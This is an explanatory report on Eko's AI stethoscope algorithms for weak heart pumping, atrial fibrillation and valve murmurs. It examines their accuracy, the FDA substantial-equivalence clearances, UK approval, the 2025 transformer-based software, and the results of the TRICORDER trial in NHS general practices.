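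Some of the algorithm's apparent errors may come from the echocardiogram it is compared with, because two people reading that test don't always agree. Guo and colleagues asked two independent readers to measure the ejection fraction of 194 patients and found a kappa of 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reader put seven patients in every hundred at 40% or below, that kappa would mean only about five of the seven were the same patients. But such disagreement mostly affects patients close to 40%, so it cannot explain why the algorithm flagged so many people with normal hearts.

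Even together, these explanations don't account for all 543 false alarms. Of these, 201 came from patients with none of the listed electrical abnormalities. At most 131 of those patients could have had a mildly reduced ejection fraction, so at least 70 had a normal ejection fraction and none of the abnormalities.

### Do false alarms predict later disease?

Supporters of the algorithm sometimes argue that a false alarm is an early warning. In the original Mayo study, people the network flagged despite a normal echocardiogram were four times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later as people it correctly cleared. Bachtiger and colleagues attribute this figure to Attia and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues cite a 2003 paper on the epidemiology of weak ventricles, apparently by mistake.

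The idea is plausible because damage might alter the heart's electrical activity before it weakens its pumping enough to show on a scan. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite similar results from a different ECG algorithm, where a positive result was linked to a 3.9-fold to 24-fold higher risk of new heart failure.

But the Mayo finding comes from the twelve-lead version with a cutoff of 35%, and nobody has yet shown the same for the stethoscope. Bachtiger and colleagues planned to follow up the patients who had false alarms in their London study. Even a fourfold increase can leave the risk low. If 1% of the correctly cleared patients later developed a weak ventricle, 4% of the falsely flagged ones would, and the other 96% would have had a worrying result without developing one.

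The early warning may also reflect signs already visible on an ordinary ECG. Left bundle branch block and long-term pacing both show up there, and both can weaken the heart over time. To show that the algorithm adds information, researchers would have to compare flagged and cleared patients with the same visible signs.

### What the network might be using

Nobody knows exactly which features of a recording produce a "yes" from the algorithm. Bachtiger and colleagues published examples of ECGs that the algorithm classified correctly and incorrectly, and saw no obvious pattern. Guo and colleagues leave the question to future research.

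Judging by its false alarms, the algorithm probably uses the width of the QRS complex or something closely related to it. It flagged 52% of patients with a wide complex and 14% of the rest. Using the width would be reasonable, because left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex, was about four times as common in patients with a low ejection fraction as in the others (18.1% and 4.3%).

The recording contains information about the heart that a patient's basic details do not. Guo and colleagues found that a formula based on age, sex, body mass index and the presence of a pacemaker had an AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the algorithm. Adding these details to the algorithm's result raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.87. These results count against the possibility that the network merely works out who is old, male or fitted with a pacemaker, all of which make a weak heart more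 likely.

Sau and Ng describe using saliency maps to investigate further. These maps highlight the parts of an ECG that most affect a network's result. They are better at exposing a network's use of a bad shortcut than at explaining how it reached a good answer. In one review of networks that diagnosed covid-19 from chest X-rays, the maps showed that many had relied on irrelevant details, such as the marker for a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. A pacemaker's electrical spikes could act as a similar shortcut for the stethoscope, since they mark people who already have heart disease.

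Sau and Ng think it is unrealistic to demand a complete explanation, because doctors use many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. That seems right for a test that only leads to a scan. But not knowing which features the algorithm uses makes it harder to predict where it will fail, so its accuracy has to be measured in each new group of patients.

### Which version the trial used

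The published accounts of the TRICORDER trial do not appear to state whether its stethoscopes ran the ECG-only version or the combined one. The DUO sent both signals to Eko's servers, but it would have done so with either version, because the murmur algorithm needed the sound.

The dates are weak evidence that the trial used the ECG-only version, at least at the start. Hodson (2026), in *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection*, writes that the trial took place in late 2023 and early 2024, and the FDA did not clear the combined version until March 28, 2024. But American clearance does not determine what a company can sell in Britain, and the protocol allowed newer software partway through the trial.

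The choice of version and cutoff would have affected the GPs' workload more than it affected the number of cases found. If 20 of 1,000 patients had a weakly pumping heart, the ECG-only version at the lower London cutoff would flag about 17 of them and raise 298 false alarms. The combined version would flag 15 or 16 and raise 213 false alarms.

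## 2015 to 2025: what regulators cleared, and the newer software

Each time the FDA cleared an Eko product, it found the product "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It made this finding for the low ejection fraction tool in March 2024, although the tool had scored lower in testing than the product Eko compared it with. The TRICORDER trial had started five months earlier, under separate British rules.

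### What substantial equivalence means

Section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires most companies with a new medical device to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it. The law divides devices into three classes, as the FDA explains in *The 510(k) Program* (2014). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, a stricter process in which the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Eko's stethoscopes and algorithms are all in Class II.

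A new device is in Class III by default, which requires premarket approval. The company can avoid that by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the company's data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective and the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. According to an archived FDA page, the agency bases its decision on the information the company submits and does not inspect the factory first.

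A new device can have several predicates that each perform only some of its functions. Eko used four for its 2020 software, according to Innolitics: one classified murmurs, one detected atrial fibrillation, one measured the electromechanical activation time, and one recorded heart sounds and ECGs. In 2022, Eko compared its structural murmur software with its 2020 software and with eMurmur ID, a rival product that already separated innocent murmurs from the rest. The 2022 software was the main predicate for the 2025 software.

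The CORE and DUO stethoscopes needed no clinical trial, and Eko relied on bench tests for both, according to Innolitics' *Eko Electronic Stethoscope System* and *Eko Model E5 System (EME5), Eko DUO*. That seems reasonable for devices that amplify sound or display an ECG and leave the interpretation to a doctor, but an algorithm that returns a yes or no needs more evidence.

### A chain of predicates

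For the low ejection fraction tool, Eko chose a predicate from Anumana, a Massachusetts company. Anumana's algorithm looks for the same condition, but in a twelve-lead ECG, and the company trained it on Mayo Clinic patient records. The FDA cleared Anumana's algorithm on September 28, 2023, and received Eko's application eight days later. The agency took almost six months to decide on that application, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

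Anumana's own predicate was Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, or abnormally thick heart muscle. Anumana argued that the products were similar because both analyse an ECG to pick out patients for further tests. The legal basis for a stethoscope that detects weak hearts therefore goes back to software for a different condition. In its comparison table, Eko describes Anumana's algorithm as "detecting signs associated with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", wording apparently copied from the description of Viz HCM.

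Both companies tested their algorithms against echocardiograms, as the summaries from FDA (2023) and Innolitics show:

| | Anumana's algorithm | Eko's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Twelve-lead ECG | Single-lead ECG and heart sounds |
| Patients | 16,000 | 3,456 |
| Recordings too poor to use | 13% | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 74.7% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 77.5% |

Anumana had set itself a target of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and Eko's tool would have missed it on both measures. The two companies tested different patients, so the gap might be smaller or larger in a direct comparison. Eko concluded that the technological differences were minor and raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA agreed.

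A less accurate tool can still be worth having where no twelve-lead machine is available. But in this case a doctor would be wrong to read "substantially equivalent" as "equally accurate".

### What each clearance permits

| Date | Product and 510(k) number | What the FDA permits |
|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2015 | CORE (K151319) | Amplifying, recording and sharing body sounds, in adults and children |
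| May 19, 2017 | DUO (K170874) | The same, plus a single-lead ECG, but not in infants under 10 kilograms |
| January 15, 2020 | Rhythm and murmur software (K192004) | Detecting murmurs, atrial fibrillation and normal sinus rhythm, in adults |
| June 29, 2022 | Structural murmur software (K213794) | Detecting murmurs, classing them as innocent or structural and timing them, in adults and children |
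| March 28, 2024 | Low ejection fraction tool (K233409) | Helping to identify an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, in adults at risk of heart failure |
| August 12, 2025 | Transformer-based software (K251494) | Detecting structural murmurs in adults and children, and atrial fibrillation in adults |

None of these products may replace a clinician's judgement, but the rules about who must check the results have loosened. Under the FDA's 2017 and 2020 wording, results were meaningful only if a physician reviewed them. The 2022 and 2024 wording refers to clinicians, who can use a result alongside their own evaluation. Any healthcare professional, or someone working under a professional's supervision, can use the 2025 software.

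Eko has also obtained clearances for other stethoscopes, including a new version of the CORE in April 2020 that both lay people and professionals may use. The CORE 500 records a three-lead ECG, and Eko used the DUO as its predicate, according to Innolitics' *CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope*.

### The limits on the low ejection fraction tool

The FDA allows clinicians to use the low ejection fraction tool only on adults at risk of heart failure. The examples of risk factors include high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, and the list is open-ended, so a GP could reasonably use the tool on a large share of older patients. The clearance would not cover screening healthy young adults.

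Running several algorithms on one recording can be awkward when the patient is obese. Obesity counts as a reason to use the low ejection fraction tool, but in its 2022 manual Eko tells doctors not to use the atrial fibrillation software on obese patients. A GP in the United States who followed both sets of instructions could use only the low ejection fraction tool on an obese patient's recording.

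The tool is cleared to analyse only recordings from the DUO. Eko obtained a clearance for the CORE 500 on the same day in March 2024. That stethoscope also records an ECG and heart sounds, but the tool's clearance does not cover it.

According to Innolitics, the recordings must also come from healthcare professionals "or other operators with at least 5 years experience" of gathering clinical data. The five years may apply to everyone or only to the "other operators". If they apply to everyone, a newly qualified nurse or doctor could not make the recording. Eko may have accepted this condition because experienced staff made the recordings in its test, but neither Eko nor the FDA gives a reason.

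Eko advises clinicians to consider referring a patient with a positive result to a cardiologist or for an echocardiogram, as the result alone is not a diagnosis. A negative result does not rule out a low ejection fraction, so a GP who already suspects heart failure should continue with the usual tests. The tool is not for monitoring people who already have heart failure, though home monitoring of heart patients was one of Eko's main ambitions for the DUO in 2017.

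Anumana's clearance excludes ECGs in which a pacemaker sets the rhythm. Surprisingly, the permitted use of Eko's tool has no such exclusion, so a clinician would have to find the warning about pacemakers in the DUO's manual.

Eko's later clearances have not relaxed these limits. The 2025 software does not check for a low ejection fraction. The CORE 300, which the FDA cleared on July 23, 2026, has no ECG and only amplifies body sounds and calculates heart rate.

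Eko also can't freely change the tool, even though it runs on the company's cloud servers. Some makers of AI devices agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which lets them make specified updates without applying again. The agency's record shows no such plan for this tool, so a significant change to the algorithm would need a new application. AccessGUDID's *ELEFT (Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool)* (2025), an entry in the US government's device database, lists the version on sale as "v7.x".

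### Why clearance does not show that patients benefit

Eko's tests for the FDA measured whether an algorithm's result matched an echocardiogram or an expert's opinion. For a patient to benefit, the GP also has to use the stethoscope on the right person and act on the result, the hospital has to do the scan without a long delay, and the patient has to receive a treatment that they would otherwise have received later or not at all. The gain then has to outweigh the cost and worry of false alarms.

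*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Researchers had tested only three of them on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

The true number may be somewhat higher. The researchers found published studies through automated searches and registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a British trial of an American device. But even if they missed dozens, the great majority of these devices would still have no such evidence.

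AuntMinnie also reports a proposal for staged evidence, with a prospective study of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of 2,000 or more afterwards. Eko's test of the low ejection fraction tool was nearly seven times the minimum size proposed for studies before clearance, but the DUO recordings in its 2020 atrial fibrillation test came from only 139 patients.

There is a reasonable case for allowing the sale of a test like this before anyone has shown that it improves patients' health. The test is painless, and a positive result leads to a scan rather than directly to a drug or an operation. Trials large enough to detect a reduction in deaths take years, and the software may have changed by the time they finish. But clinics then have to buy the device without knowing whether it will help their patients.

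The FDA sometimes gives a promising product a "breakthrough" designation to speed up its development and review. This does not mean that the agency has cleared the product, as Eko acknowledged in BioSpace's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Designation to Eko's ECG-Based Low Ejection Fraction Screening Algorithm*. The FDA gave the designation to an ECG-based version of the low ejection fraction algorithm before it cleared the combined tool.

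### Britain allowed all three algorithms first

In Britain, the DUO and its algorithms carry the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark as Class IIa devices, the second lowest of four risk classes. The manufacturer of a Class IIa device hires an approved body to check whether it meets the legal requirements. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorises these bodies and oversees the system, but does not review each Class IIa device itself.

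This allowed the TRICORDER trial to start in October 2023 with all three algorithms. That month, Eko asked the FDA to clear the low ejection fraction tool, so for the trial's first five months British GPs could use an algorithm for this condition that American doctors could not yet buy. The American limits, including the one on operators' experience, do not apply to British practices.

The FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) application, with the size of the test and the main results, but British approved bodies publish nothing comparable for Class IIa devices. This makes it harder to tell which version of each algorithm the mark covered when the trial began.

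The UKCA mark permits the sale of the device but does not establish whether the NHS should pay for it. NICE assesses some medical technologies for that purpose, weighing their benefits against their costs.

The European Union requires a separate CE mark. The DUO stethoscope presumably has one, since Girodmedical supplies it in France. But the algorithms are medical devices in their own right, and a shop's listing for the stethoscope is no evidence that European doctors may use the algorithms.

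### What a transformer does differently

The software that the FDA cleared in August 2025 replaces two of the three algorithms, the ones for atrial fibrillation and murmurs. It came too late to be in the trial's protocol, and Eko tested it on recordings from the CORE and CORE 500, not the DUO.

Eko calls it the first FDA-cleared foundation model for heart disease. A foundation model is a network that developers first train on a very large, general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. Mathew and colleagues had published Eko's research on such models the year before. The product's full name includes "Transformers", but the description in the FDA summary mentions only "deep neural networks".

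Each filter in a convolutional network covers a short stretch of the waveform, so the network must combine the filters' outputs over several layers to compare distant beats. A transformer can compare them in a single layer. It cuts the recording into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. For each piece, it then scores the relevance of all the pieces, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the pieces in those proportions.

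Suppose the network is processing a piece that contains a QRS complex and scores three other pieces 2, 1 and 0. The usual method raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11. This produces weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the piece that scored 2 has the most influence on the blend. During training, software adjusts the network so that the most useful pieces tend to get the highest scores.

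This could help with atrial fibrillation because the evidence is spread across the whole recording. A gap of 640 milliseconds near the start means little until the network compares it with later gaps. If Eko cut the 7,500 ECG values of a 15-second DUO recording into pieces of 50, there would be 150 pieces and 22,500 scores to calculate in each round of comparison. (The real piece size is not public.)

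### Learning from four million unlabelled recordings

The larger change may be in the training. Eko developed its 2022 murmur software on about 15,000 heart sound recordings, using a kind of training that needs a label for each recording. For the new software, it used more than four million recordings of heart sounds and ECGs, according to MedTech Innovator's *Eko Health Receives First FDA Clearance for Cardiac Foundation Model*. If each lasts 15 seconds, listening to them all once would take a cardiologist almost two years without a break.

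Pretraining avoids this problem because the recordings provide the answers. In one common method, software hides part of a waveform and trains the network to fill it in. To do this well, the network has to learn regularities such as the "dub" that follows the "lub", or the QRS complex that follows a P wave. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of labelled recordings to teach it which patterns indicate atrial fibrillation or a structural murmur.

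Pretraining does not remove the limits of the labels used in this second stage. If those labels depended on what cardiologists could hear, the new software is no better equipped than the old software to find silent valve disease.

### A large gain for atrial fibrillation and none for murmurs

Accuracy figures from separate tests are hard to compare, because the patients, stethoscopes and rules for difficult recordings all differ. But the FDA summary also gives results for the old and new programs on what it describes as the same test recordings:

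| Condition | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 2020 | 73.1% | 97.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2025 | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Structural murmur | 2022 | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| Structural murmur | 2025 | 83.4% | 86.0% |

The atrial fibrillation test used 1,256 recordings from 314 people, all made with the CORE 500. The 2020 software scored 73.1% on this test and 100% on its original one. The change of stethoscope may partly explain the gap, because Eko had designed that software for two other stethoscopes, the DUO and the CORE. The original figure also left out every recording that the software could not classify. The new test is therefore a weak guide to how often the 2020 software misses atrial fibrillation on a DUO.

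The new software found far more cases but also raised more false alarms. If a GP tested 1,000 people, 20 of whom had atrial fibrillation during the recording, these figures would give:

| | 2020 software | 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 20 | 15 | 19 |
| False alarms, of 980 | 23 | 58 |
| Share of flagged people who were true cases | 39% | 25% |

Finding four more cases is probably worth 35 more false alarms, since a hospital ECG can quickly rule out most of them and an untreated case can lead to a stroke. But Eko promised "greater specificity" for both conditions in its announcement, and for atrial fibrillation the specificity fell. The confidence intervals for the two programs do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

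For murmurs, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also odd. The 2022 software scored almost exactly what it had in its original test (85.6% and 84.4%), and both tests included 615 people. Yet a third of the original recordings came from the DUO, while the 2025 set has none from the DUO and almost half from the CORE 500. Either the match is a coincidence or Eko took the older software's figures largely from the older recordings, which would make the comparison unfair.

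The new software detected 81.7% of structural murmurs in adults, whereas the 2022 software detected 90.2% in its original test. These figures don't establish that the new software is worse for adults, because they come from different sets of recordings and the FDA summary does not split its direct comparison of the two versions by age. Eko also excluded 259 of the 2,460 heart sound recordings from the new test because the cardiologists could not agree on them. These recordings are probably the hardest to classify, so excluding them makes the software look better than it would in a clinic.

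The new software now grades its positive results as "high likelihood" or "moderate likelihood". If a quarter of adults tested had a structural murmur, 88.9% of the high-likelihood results and 57.5% of the moderate ones would be correct. In general practice, fewer adults would have one. If 5% did, the same accuracy would make about 56% of the high-likelihood results correct, but only 18% of the moderate ones. A GP could refer patients with high-likelihood results for an echocardiogram straight away and listen again to those with moderate ones.

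## 2023 to 2026: what the device found in NHS general practices

In the TRICORDER trial, GP practices that received the Eko DUO diagnosed no more heart failure than practices that did not. But patients whom clinicians examined with the device were more than twice as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. Clinicians chose whom to examine, so their own suspicions, rather than the algorithms, may explain some or all of that difference.

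### From the recording to the next test

The trial team put a DUO in each consulting room of the 96 practices and gave the clinicians one training session. The device replaced the ordinary stethoscope, and GPs, nurses and physician associates used it when they saw fit. Patients gave verbal consent, as they would for any physical examination. The clinician made a 15-second recording over the pulmonary position to get the algorithms' three results.

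Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) describes the people examined as having symptoms of heart failure. But Kelshiker and colleagues set no conditions about which patients could have the test, and the local guideline for heart failure also covered people in whom the GP had little or no suspicion of it. A summary of that guideline hung next to each stethoscope. The full flowchart is in the draft protocol that Kelshiker and colleagues submitted for peer review:

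| GP's suspicion of heart failure | Algorithm's result | What the GP should do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Low ejection fraction | Order the NT-proBNP blood test. If it is above 400, refer urgently and start treatment |
| Suspected | Normal | Order the blood test. Below 400, consider another diagnosis; from 400 to 2,000, refer routinely; above 2,000, refer urgently |
| Little or none | Low ejection fraction | Order the blood test. If it is above 400, refer urgently and start treatment; if it is below 400, continue usual care |
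| Little or none | Normal | Continue usual care |

If a GP already suspected heart failure, the patient was supposed to have the blood test whatever the algorithm found. So if GPs followed the guideline exactly, most of the extra diagnoses would have to come from patients they did not suspect. But Lawson and colleagues found that GPs often fail to order the test for patients with typical symptoms, so a flag could have reminded them to order it. A flag could also speed up referral, since a patient with a level of 1,000 would get an urgent referral instead of a routine one.

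The guideline let GPs start treatment before a heart scan. If the stethoscope flagged a patient and a blood test showed raised NT-proBNP, the GP could prescribe small doses of one or two drugs, such as ramipril and bisoprolol, chosen according to blood pressure, heart rate and kidney function. This could save weeks, but atrial fibrillation can make both tests wrong. It raises NT-proBNP, and in the American test the low ejection fraction algorithm falsely flagged half of the patients who had permanent atrial fibrillation and a usable ECG. Someone with atrial fibrillation and a normal ejection fraction could therefore meet both conditions for treatment.

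The flowchart has no steps for the other two algorithms, which detect atrial fibrillation and valve disease. If either condition was flagged, a GP would presumably have ordered the usual hospital ECG or echocardiogram.

### Why the trial randomised practices

Kelshiker and colleagues randomised whole practices rather than individual patients because a GP with a DUO would almost inevitably use it on some patients and not others, and because the NHS manages money and data by practice. Everyone knew which practices had the device.

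Randomisation ran from October 30, 2023 to May 22, 2024. Each practice had an even chance of receiving the device, and an imbalance like the 96 to 109 split is common by chance. The protocol included practices in North West London and North Wales, but Digital Health reports that all 205 were in North West London, so it is unclear whether any Welsh practices contributed to the results.

The researchers counted new diagnoses in NHS records over 12 months, including those made in hospital, and had no contact with patients. One main outcome was the number of people newly diagnosed with any type of heart failure, including types the algorithm does not look for. The other was whether those diagnoses were made in the community or during a hospital admission.

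This design allowed researchers to follow 1.5 million people cheaply, but a count of diagnoses does not measure whether the algorithms were right. Florian Klinglmueller pointed out in a comment on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that a doctor could raise the count by rolling a die and diagnosing heart failure on every six. The blog's author, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, agreed that diagnostic accuracy would probably have been a better main outcome.

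Comparing the device to a die is slightly unfair, because a GP would normally order tests before recording heart failure. But even random flags would lead to more blood tests, and some would find real disease. A rise in diagnoses would therefore have been good evidence that giving practices the device helps patients get diagnosed, but weaker evidence that the algorithms flag the right patients.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from about 17 to 22 heart failure diagnoses per practice. (The protocol calls this a 22% increase, but adding 5 to 17 is an increase of 29%.)

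### The randomised result

The main comparison was by intention to treat, which means that it included every registered patient according to the practice's assigned group, whether or not anyone had examined them with the device. Medcalf gives the numbers of diagnoses, and Kelshiker and colleagues give the numbers of patients:

| | Practices with the DUO | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
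| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| New heart failure diagnoses | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Diagnoses per practice | 14.0 | 18.2 |

The raw rate was lower in the practices with the device (ratio 0.82). Kelshiker and colleagues report an adjusted ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a lot because patients in the same practice are not independent. They share doctors and a neighbourhood, and a few large practices with many elderly patients can shift the total for a whole group. If every patient were treated as independent, the raw ratio would have a confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.88, and the stethoscope would appear to have prevented GPs from diagnosing heart failure.

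The planned analysis allowed for this by treating the practice as a "random effect", which means it assumed that rates vary between practices for reasons unrelated to the device. Suppose two practices each have 10,000 patients and 20 diagnoses, and a third has 30,000 patients and 90 diagnoses. The pooled rate is 2.6 per 1,000, which is closer to the large practice's rate because it has most of the patients, while the average of the three practices' rates is 2.33. A random-effects model gives a figure between the two, so one unusual large practice has less influence than it does on the pooled rate.

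The researchers also calculated rates per patient-year, which accounts for people who joined or left a practice during the trial. This adjustment alone would explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.94 only if patients in the DUO practices were followed for about 13% less time on average. The published summaries do not show how much each adjustment contributed.

Average age does not explain the lower raw rate. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, gives an average of 44.5 years in the practices with the device and 43.5 in the others, which would suggest slightly more heart failure in the first group. However, the groups could still differ in their number of very old patients, who account for much of the heart failure.

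The upper end of the confidence interval is an increase of only 2%, far below the rise the researchers had hoped for. StatsChat reasonably calls this evidence against a meaningful benefit from giving practices the device. The share of diagnoses made in the community did not rise significantly either, and Hinze reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

Under the protocol, practices would take part for 18 months, and the steering committee could stop the trial after 12 if it seemed futile. The published results cover 12 months. It is unclear from the summaries whether the committee stopped the trial early.

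### Falling use

Medcalf attributes the result mainly to doctors not using the device consistently. After 12 months, 70% of the practices given the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health. Kelshiker told both outlets that the device added steps to routine care and was poorly integrated with electronic health records.

With an ordinary stethoscope, a GP only has to listen. To use the algorithms, the GP also had to open the app on a phone, get a clean recording and act on up to three flags, all within a short appointment. The protocol listed integration with health records and repeat training among the possible remedies if use was low.

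Still, the practices made more recordings in total than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. They estimated in the protocol that each practice would have at least 60 suitable patients a year. The 972 clinicians who used the device made 12,725 examinations, or about 133 per practice. That is 11 a month per practice, above the average of five below which the steering committee would have considered stepping in, but only about one a month per clinician. Practices also differed widely, because if 70% of them eventually used the device little or not at all, a minority must have made many of the later recordings.

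The original target looks very optimistic. Five extra diagnoses from 60 examinations would be one for every 12 patients, and even with 133 examinations it would be one for every 27. The algorithm would have had to find new cases at this rate among patients GPs chose freely, although it looks for only one type of heart failure. More examinations would have helped, but the trial could have missed its target even if every practice had used the device as often as planned.

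### The matched comparison

The clinicians examined at most 1.8% of the patients registered at their practices. In a second analysis, the researchers therefore compared the examined patients with similar patients from the usual-care practices who had seen a clinician face to face at least once. This analysis leaves out about half of the examined patients because, according to StatsChat, the researchers could not link them to the records they needed.

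Examined patients had significantly more diagnoses of all three conditions. StatsChat quotes the rate ratios and their 95% confidence intervals. The width of each interval also allows a rough estimate of the number of diagnoses behind it, if each group had about 6,400 people:

| Condition | Rate ratio | Estimated diagnoses, examined patients | Estimated diagnoses, matched patients | Examinations per extra diagnosis |
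|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) | 35 | 15 | About 300 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) | 91 | 26 | About 100 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) | 35 | 18 | About 400 |

The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers probably widened the intervals to allow for differences between practices. But the estimates help reconcile the two results. If the device caused 20 extra heart failure diagnoses in half of the examined patients, it would have caused about 40 in all of them. That would be an increase of about 3% over the roughly 1,300 diagnoses that the practices would have made anyway. The trial was far too small to distinguish that increase from no effect, even with 1.5 million patients.

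The randomised result therefore does not disprove the matched one, because few people were examined. Even if the device more than doubled diagnoses among them, the practices' totals would barely have changed.

The same estimates weaken the claim that the device only needs to be used more. At one extra diagnosis per 300 examinations, a practice would need about 1,500 examinations a year to find five extra cases of heart failure, which is roughly 30 a week and 11 times as many as the practices did. The yield would probably also fall as GPs examined healthier patients, while false alarms would continue.

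### Missed disease or existing suspicion

Supporters of the device read the matched comparison as evidence that it finds disease GPs would otherwise miss. Diagnoses rose for all three conditions, and none of the confidence intervals includes 1. Patients examined with the device were also diagnosed sooner, according to Hinze. She quotes Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia, who was not part of the trial team and thinks the stethoscope can support diagnosis in everyday practice if doctors use it consistently. The earlier American trial of Mayo's twelve-lead algorithm makes the supporters' reading more plausible, because the group randomly assigned to use the algorithm had more diagnoses of weak hearts.

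The other explanation is that doctors used the device when they already suspected heart disease. Klinglmueller notes that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, all of which make heart disease more likely. Matching can correct for this if the records are accurate. Researchers typically use a propensity score, which estimates how likely each patient was to be examined, given everything in the data. They then compare examined and unexamined patients with similar scores.

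But matching cannot remove a difference that is missing from the data. A GP may decide to listen to a patient's heart because the patient is short of breath after walking from the waiting room. Unless the GP records the breathlessness in a form researchers can use, the patient will be matched with someone of the same age and medical history who came about a sore knee.

Suppose 1,000 patients are examined with the device and matched with 1,000 others of the same ages and medical histories. Of the examined patients, 200 are breathless, compared with 50 of the matched ones. If 10% of breathless patients and 0.5% of the others are diagnosed with heart failure within a year, there will be 24 diagnoses among the examined patients and about 10 among the matched ones. The ratio is nearly 2.5, slightly higher than in the trial, even though the device has no effect on diagnoses in this example.

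The large ratio for atrial fibrillation fits both explanations. Atrial fibrillation is the easiest of the three conditions to detect on the recording, but also the easiest for a GP to suspect beforehand from the pulse. A GP who confirmed that suspicion with the DUO would have arranged an ECG anyway.

Patients whom doctors already suspect of having heart disease also tend to be diagnosed sooner, so faster diagnosis does not settle the question. The missing half of the examined patients could add to the problem. If clinicians entered patients' details more carefully when they expected to find something, the patients the researchers could link would be sicker than the rest.

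A third possibility is that the examination helped but the algorithms contributed little. A GP who takes the time to examine someone's heart may order a blood test whatever the app shows. The matched patients had all seen a clinician, but not necessarily one who listened to their heart. A fairer comparison would be with patients whom a GP had examined with an ordinary stethoscope. An even better test would give every practice the device and hide the algorithms' results from a randomly chosen half of the practices.

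The device probably found some disease that doctors would have missed, since the algorithms detect real signs and GPs leave many patients with symptoms untested. But the ratio of 2.33 likely overstates its effect, perhaps greatly, because doctors in this trial were completely free to select patients, and they do so for reasons they don't write down.

### Accuracy in ordinary use

Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the people the algorithm flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to Digital Health. The researchers now advise using the device only for patients with symptoms that suggest a heart problem, not for routine checks.

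One in three flags was a true case. The American accuracy figures would predict only 7% if 2% of patients had a low ejection fraction. For the same accuracy to produce one in three, about 12% of the examined patients would need to have a low ejection fraction. This suggests that GPs mostly chose patients at high risk, which is sensible medical practice but also supports the view that they already had suspicions.

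The figure probably does not cover everyone the algorithm flagged. If the software raised false alarms as often as in the American test, it would have flagged at least 2,500 patients in 12,725 examinations, and a third of those, more than 800 people, would have heart failure. Yet the 96 practices recorded only 1,342 new diagnoses among all their patients, and they used the device on fewer than 2% of them. Perhaps the figure counts only people who had further tests, or includes patients who already had a diagnosis. The algorithm may also have flagged a smaller share of patients than in the American test.

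Klinglmueller's comment supports the last of these. He says the trial's own estimates were a sensitivity of 20% to 40% and a specificity above 90%, and that he could not find how the researchers determined who really had each condition. In the American test, the sensitivity for a low ejection fraction was 77.5%.

If the researchers compared flags with diagnoses in the records, some of the drop in sensitivity is easy to explain. Half of heart failure patients may have an ejection fraction above 40%, and a correct "no" from the algorithm for one of them would count as a miss. With the American accuracy figures, that mix would give a sensitivity of about 50% for all types of heart failure combined, so it would not fully explain a fall to 40% or below. The rest could be due to poor recordings, people who developed the disease months after the examination, differences between software versions,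 or worse performance by the algorithm in ordinary GP surgeries.

Publicity for the trial's launch had raised expectations. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* cites a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80% from the earlier London study. Those figures closely match the best result from combining two recordings, but the trial team taught clinicians to make only the chest recording, which alone had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%.

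### The matched result came first

The public heard about the matched comparison almost five months before the randomised one. Bachtiger's *TRICORDER* (2025) presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress, held from August 29 to September 1, 2025. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) reported that heart failure diagnoses were twice as common among people whom clinicians had examined with the device. Diagnostics World's *AI-Stethoscope Increases Cardiac Condition Diagnoses in Routine Care* (2025) introduced similar figures as results from one of the largest randomised evaluations of AI in routine care, without mentioning that they did not come from the randomised comparison.

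The Lancet published the full paper on January 28, 2026. Lumley points out on StatsChat that the trial had already finished by the time of the congress, so only the analysis had changed. He credits the researchers and the journal with putting the randomised result first in the paper, but is less impressed by the journal's publicity, which said the stethoscopes "show promise".

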